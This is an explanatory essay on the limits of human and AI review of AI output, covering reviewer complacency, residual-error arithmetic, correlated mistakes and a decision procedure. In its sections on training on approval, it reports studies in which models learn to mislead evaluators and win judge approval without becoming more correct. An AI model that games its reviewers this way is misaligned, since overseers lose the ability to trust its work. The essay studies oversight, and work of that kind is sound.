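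Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company might then rationally drop the human check, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers alert. Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that fails predictably, so that people know where to look.

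### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If reviewers record a verdict before seeing the machine's, its suggestion can't influence that first verdict. The best evidence for this order comes from EduPanel, where reviewers scored the videos first and then rarely moved their scores towards a planted error.

The order may also affect which errors people catch. EduPanel's reviewers objected more often to large errors than to small ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people could adjust an algorithm's estimates, but were less likely to adjust those with larger errors and tended to change them by less when they did. Someone with no figure of their own may not realise how far off an estimate is, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differ in much besides the order.

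No trial seems to have directly compared reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing the AI output with reviewers who make it afterwards. Sánchez favours clinicians forming their own hypotheses before consulting the system, but presents this as an untested proposal. A first estimate doesn't help reviewers who know too little to make a sound one. Recchia's participants gave a first estimate for every question and still grew more confident in wrong answers.

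The main drawback is that the reviewer has to spend time doing the work that the AI was supposed to save. For the emergency physicians in Seoul, writing a discharge note and then editing the AI's draft would have taken more than three times as long as editing alone. A quicker compromise that could also expose omissions might be to write down only what the note must contain, such as the patient's allergies and the date of the next appointment, before opening the draft.

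### Warning about particular errors

General warnings have not worked well. Recchia's participants knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its limits. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," says Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the teacher experiment, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. She wants training to show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and her team is still developing such a course.

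A specific warning shows the reviewer where to look. A reviewer can follow "This system often invents quotations, so open the source of each one", whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence. The nearest evidence comes from training people to spot fake images, where written tips with example pictures helped more than an explanation of how generators work. The scientists who checked answers about their own papers also seemed to find more errors with a list of 20 types to look for.

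A reviewer who has been warned about invented quotations may pay less attention to a wrong dose, and a warning can cause false alarms. Warnings also go out of date when the model changes, so someone has to record the errors that reviewers and users find and rewrite the warning for each new version.

### Seeding errors to keep reviewers alert

Seeded errors can help reviewers catch more errors, as well as test them, because they make errors less rare. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and the organisation plants errors in another 5% of the queue, so that about 6% of the items reviewers see contain an error. For the reviewer in the table, the best cut-off would move from 2.2 to 1.3, and the catch rate would rise from 13% to 41%. The false-alarm rate would still be below 1%.

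These figures apply to a reviewer who adjusts perfectly to the new base rate and can't tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers may learn to wait for the obvious ones. The organisation also has to pay for making the errors, for the time reviewers spend on them and for a reliable way of removing them.

It could also change the cut-off by changing what counts as good work. With a base rate of 1%, the best cut-off returns to the midpoint if one missed error counts as much as 99 false alarms. That weighting is reasonable in many settings. For example, a missed overdose can kill a patient, while a false alarm may take up two minutes of a pharmacist's time. But reviewers will apply this weighting only if their managers reward them accordingly and don't complain about the extra flags.

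### Holding reviewers accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, people played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, one by claiming the shop was open 24 hours a day and the other by offering free shipping on every order. Some participants were told that they must check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others were told that they had to do only a basic check and that no manager would review the posts.

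People who felt less accountable reported more complacency about checking, and more complacent people were more likely to approve the two wrong posts. Complacency made no difference to decisions on the two correct posts, so it seems to have made people worse at catching errors rather than more willing to approve posts in general. Lower accountability was also linked to more complacency, and complacency to more accepted errors, among 160 retail workers checking an AI summary of customer reviews and in a third experiment with an advertising email.

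This evidence is weaker than it first seems. In all three experiments, accountability had no significant direct link to accepting errors once the analysis controlled for complacency, which participants reported themselves. The two groups in the first experiment also felt almost equally accountable, at 6.1 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Le and Kunz report regression coefficients, not the share of errors each group accepted, so the results don't show how much accountability would raise a catch rate.

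In the later experiments, feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complex and people also had other urgent work. Complacent people were less willing to check when they shared a task with colleagues, perhaps because each assumed that someone else would do it. Making people answer for the result weakened the link between complacency and accepting errors more than making them answer for following the procedure. An organisation could therefore put one person's name on each approval and ask that person about any error found later.

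Following up on reviews takes a manager's time and may lead reviewers to flag everything to protect themselves, but formal responsibility without any follow-up may achieve little. Clinicians are responsible for what goes into a patient's record, but *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) found that 56 regular AI users at a Romanian hospital checked only about 70% of AI drafts line by line, by their own estimate. If they caught 80% of the errors in the drafts they checked and none in the others, they would catch 56% overall. Almost two-thirds had already come across an error that could have affected a patient, and users who trusted AI more checked a smaller share of its drafts.

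## Calculating when human inspection is no longer enough

An organisation that has measured its reviewers can estimate how many errors will still get past them. The calculation uses the base rate *p*, the catch rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Of all outputs, reviewers pass a share *p*(1 − *h*) that is wrong and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) that is good. The residual error rate is therefore

*p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

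Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 44% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of good outputs, as EduPanel's reviewers did with an AI system's scores. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong. The reviewers catch 88 of these and pass the other 112, along with 8,820 good outputs, so about 1.25% of the outputs they pass are wrong. They also flag 980 good outputs, so only about 8% of the outputs they flag are wrong. Someone who has to follow up twelve flags to find one error may soon stop taking them seriously. The 44% is probably too high for this case, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

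The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of wrong outputs for each good one:

odds after review = odds before review × (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

For these reviewers, the multiplier is 0.62, whatever the base rate. Reviewers who flag at random have equal catch and false-alarm rates, so their multiplier is 1 and their review doesn't lower the error rate. The formula also gives the catch rate needed to reach a target error rate. With a base rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, reducing the error rate to 0.5% requires a catch rate of 78%, and reducing it to 0.1% requires 96%.

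### Adding a second reviewer

The obvious remedy is to have a second person check everything the first one passed. The table assumes that both reviewers have the same catch and false-alarm rates and raise false alarms independently of each other.

| Review of 10,000 outputs | Errors passed | Good outputs flagged | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| One reviewer | 112 | 980 | 1.25% |
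| Two reviewers, independent misses | 63 | 1,862 | 0.78% |
| Two reviewers, identical misses | 112 | 1,862 | 1.39% |

If the two reviewers miss the same errors, the residual rate is higher than with one reviewer, because the second reviewer removes 882 good outputs and no bad ones. Even if their misses are independent, adding reviewers soon becomes impractical. It would take seven to get below 0.1%, and together they would flag more than half of the good outputs.

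Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes AI classifiers that screen chatbot responses for harmful content. One classifier confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. A second missed about 11% of harmful responses overall, so it should have missed about three of those 30 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It missed 15, which means it caught half of the 30 instead of about 90%.

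The calculation should therefore use the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer catches, not the second reviewer's overall catch rate. An organisation can measure this share by giving the second reviewer the seeded errors that the first one passed.

### A better model and the same reviewer

The catch rate also depends on which errors the model makes. In this invented example, a model makes 100 errors in a given amount of work, 80 easy to spot and 20 hard. The reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A newer model doing the same work makes far fewer easy errors but nearly as many hard ones.

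| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Escaped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| New model | 8 | 16 | 9 | 15 | 37% |

The new model is better, and fewer errors escape. But the reviewer, who is as skilled as before, now catches half as large a share of the model's errors. An organisation that assumed a catch rate of 74% would expect about six of the new model's 24 errors to escape, but 15 would. If it trusted the new model with twice as much work, 30 errors would escape, more than with the old model.

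*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI judge of robots. The judge accepted 31.1% of one kind of failure, called a hover, before the robot's control policy improved. Afterwards, the same judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers, although nobody had optimised the policy against it.

### How training on approval selects errors

Training on reviewers' verdicts can produce the same shift more directly. Suppose the developer of the old model in the table keeps only the outputs that the reviewer approved and trains the next model to imitate them. The training data then contains 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones, so the share of hard errors has risen from 20% to 69%. If the next model makes errors in those proportions, the reviewer will catch 35% of them. After another round, 95% of the errors are hard and the reviewer catches 14%.

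Errors also become rarer in this example, so approval is still a useful training signal. Reinforcement learning can do worse because it favours whatever raises approval. If a model can learn to sound right more easily than to be right, hard errors may become more common. Reviewers give models some opportunity to win approval by sounding right. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent, well-structured answers invited trust, and evaluators tended to fill in gaps and resolve contradictions for the model.

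Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. The models' answers became hardly more accurate, but evaluators under time pressure accepted more of them, including more of the wrong ones.

That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code. They found that in a reading task, the training process had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. A model trained on such examples can learn little except how to sound convincing. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model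 and made some other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

Later evidence comes mostly from AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small language models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the answers they had accepted. In the main test, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated. This is good evidence that training on the judge's approval caused the inflation.

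The errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

However, Zhou had deliberately made the models answer without showing their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. When they could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right. The danger is greatest when a model often gets the work wrong and its judge can't solve the problem.

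*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another example, a robot experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the robot had completed the task did not significantly increase those failures.

Not every weakness in a checker gets worse in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect checkers, cites a case in which faulty programming tests accepted some wrong answers, but such answers didn't become more common over 800 training steps. Accuracy also matters, as judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than when it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

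### Unfamiliar and correlated mistakes

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives two reasons besides selection why errors by AI agents doing safety research may be harder to find than a human researcher's. First, the agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Second, agents that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes. If ten papers all suggest that a new model is safe but share one false assumption, a reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

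The paper has no experiment, but other studies can be used to check its claims. Its claim about correlation has strong support. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one to believe.

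Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, and found that it increased as models became more capable.

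People repeat each other's mistakes too, so the argument depends on how AI reviewers compare with human ones. For peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of the points they raised, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore examine a paper from fewer angles than a panel of people.

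The evidence about unfamiliar mistakes is weaker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* identified 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, such as losing track of material spread across several files. This supports the claim that AI systems err differently from people, but the study could list only weaknesses that scientists had noticed. Strange mistakes can be easier to see than ordinary ones, and training on approval would tend to remove those that are. The dangerous mistakes are strange ones in places reviewers don't look, which might include file names. Reviewers can learn to check those places after somebody finds the first example. For kinds of mistakes that nobody has found yet, the argument that human inspection is not enough is plausible but untested.

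### When the model is better than the expert

The calculations so far have assumed that a human knows the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't always true. The researchers collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists, each with a known answer, and gave them to AI agents. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

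An expert who reviewed Astra's work by comparing it with their own would have raised a false alarm each time. Training the model on those verdicts would have penalised correct physics.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model is right 98% of the time and an expert 90%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 12% of problems, and the model will be right in about 83% of those disagreements, so most of the errors the expert flags will not be errors. If the expert overrules the model every time they disagree, the accuracy of the final answers falls from 98% to 90%.

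The expert's work is still useful because, on these assumptions, the expert's answer differs from the model's wherever the model is wrong. Someone has to settle each disagreement by other means, as Chandra and colleagues did by returning to the derivations. This works less well if the expert and the model make the same mistake, since nobody has a reason to look again when their answers agree. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

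Zhou gives a limit on the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept if they work out their own answer first and accept the model's only if it matches. They can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake themselves, so the share can't exceed their own error rate on those problems. Making an AI judge commit to an answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, and the problems had single numerical answers that were easy to compare. A reviewer who can't solve the problem isn't protected this way, and no comparable limit applies to an essay or a treatment plan with many acceptable versions.

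### AI reviewers, proof of origin and checks that can be run

AI reviewers are cheap and can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to various AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so their misses overlapped less than the research on multiple-choice questions would suggest. A paper gives different systems many places to look for faults, whereas a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. The scores also depend on how hard Litvak made the errors. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of them.

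All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper, for instance, no longer contained its statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Human reviewers are also bad at noticing omissions, so adding an AI reviewer may help least with the errors that people most need help finding.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all the systems together made more than 3,600. Many of these were presumably duplicates or real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them to find out. Other tests of AI reviewers suggest that false alarms are manageable. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed 83.2% of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published papers, though the checker found only 60% of the errors planted in a separate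 test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems and found false-positive rates below 10% for most.

An AI reviewer should add more to a human review than to another AI review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that about a quarter of the points AI systems raised were ones no human reviewer had raised.

But an AI reviewer that makes different mistakes from people is of little use if it catches almost nothing. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell genuine photographs from AI-made copies. The photographs were of the kind used in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. On pictures from the two strongest generators, people did no better than chance. The AI models never called a genuine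 photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those generators. A flag from such a model is therefore strong evidence of forgery, but a pass is almost no evidence that the picture is genuine.

Tan and colleagues recommend adding proof of origin, though their experiment didn't test it. One example is C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. In principle, this avoids the difficulty of judging appearance, because a better image generator doesn't make a signature easier to forge. But it can't show that a genuine photograph is honest, since someone can photograph damage they caused themselves. Many real photographs will also have no record, so rejecting them all would produce a high false-alarm rate. Proof of origin doesn't help people find errors in a document they already know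 is AI-written.

For errors in content, the best addition to human inspection is a check that can be run, such as executing code, recalculating a figure or opening a cited source. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues on astrophysics papers, a Claude model caught 79% of planted numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also write and run code. For mathematical errors, the rate rose from 55% to 71%. Their own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature well.

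Even the system that opened the sources missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, because it still had to interpret the text correctly. Running code also has limits, because a program can pass every test and still contain an error that no test covers.

### Whether a check is worth its cost

According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a check is worth making if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the effort it takes. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer could compare each figure in a short business brief with company filings. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and a missed error as a loss of 600 minutes, so checking every brief was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of them (27/600) contained an error.

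The reviewer largely followed this arithmetic. When told that 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of them, and when told the rate was 10% or more, it checked everything. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Under the values set in the experiment, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average loss of 135 minutes. The experiment tested only one AI model, which was given these values explicitly, so it isn't evidence about how people would behave.

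The 4.5% threshold also assumes that a full check finds every error, as it did in the experiment. For a reviewer who catches a share *h* of errors, the threshold is

cost of checking ÷ (*h* × loss from a missed error)

With a catch rate of 44%, the break-even error rate rises to about 10%. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, a 27-minute check prevents an average loss of about five minutes, and it is worthwhile only if a missed error causes a loss of more than about 51 hours of work. An error in a drug dose could easily do that, but a wrong date in an internal memo usually won't. Time spent on false alarms raises the threshold further.

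Under the rule, an organisation should sometimes drop a check even though many errors remain. Suppose the two models in the easy-and-hard example each produced 1,000 outputs. Using Lijo's figures, reviewing the old model's work takes 27 minutes per output and prevents a loss of 44 minutes. Reviewing the new model's work prevents a loss of only five minutes per output. The organisation would save time by dropping that review, but 24 errors would then go uncaught instead of 15. It would have to decide separately whether either number is acceptable.

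An organisation that isn't sure of its AI system's error rate should lean towards checking. In Lijo's mathematical model, overestimating the system's reliability tenfold costs nearly five times as much as underestimating it tenfold. Under the 3/*n* rule, an organisation can show that fewer than 4.5% of outputs are wrong by thoroughly checking about 67 and finding no errors. If the reviewer catches only 44% of errors, the same result shows only that the error rate is below about 10%.

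### A decision procedure

An organisation can combine these calculations as follows, separately for each type of error:

1. Decide what share of released outputs may contain the error. The limit for a wrong dose should be far lower than the limit for a misspelt name.
2. Estimate the base rate from a sample that someone has checked thoroughly against the sources. Measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate with seeded errors typical of the current model. Use the pessimistic end of each estimate.
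3. Calculate the residual error rate. If it is within the limit and the check is worth its cost, rely on inspection, and test again when the model changes. If the base rate is already within the limit, the cost rule alone can decide whether to inspect.
4. If the residual rate is too high, supplement inspection. Use a check that can be run if there is one, and proof of origin if the concern is forgery. Otherwise, add another reviewer, human or AI. Measure how many of the first reviewer's misses the addition catches, then calculate again.
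5. Stop counting inspection as a safeguard if reviewers flag wrong outputs no more often than good ones, or if nobody can recognise the error well enough to build a test for it. Do the same if the model is right more often than the reviewer and nobody has another way to settle their disagreements. In all these cases, treat the residual error rate as equal to the base rate.

Suppose the organisation in the first example, with a base rate of 2%, sets its limit at 0.5%. One reviewer leaves a residual rate of 1.25%, and adding a second whose misses are independent lowers it to 0.78%, so neither arrangement is enough. An automatic check that caught 70% of the first reviewer's misses and raised no false alarms would bring the rate within the limit, to about 0.4%.

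If no such check exists and reviewers can't recognise the errors, the organisation has to plan for 2% of outputs being wrong. It can limit the system to work where mistakes are easy to undo, or wait for a model with a lower error rate that it can measure in some other way. Reviewers may still read the outputs and sometimes catch an error, but their approval shouldn't count as a reason to release an output.
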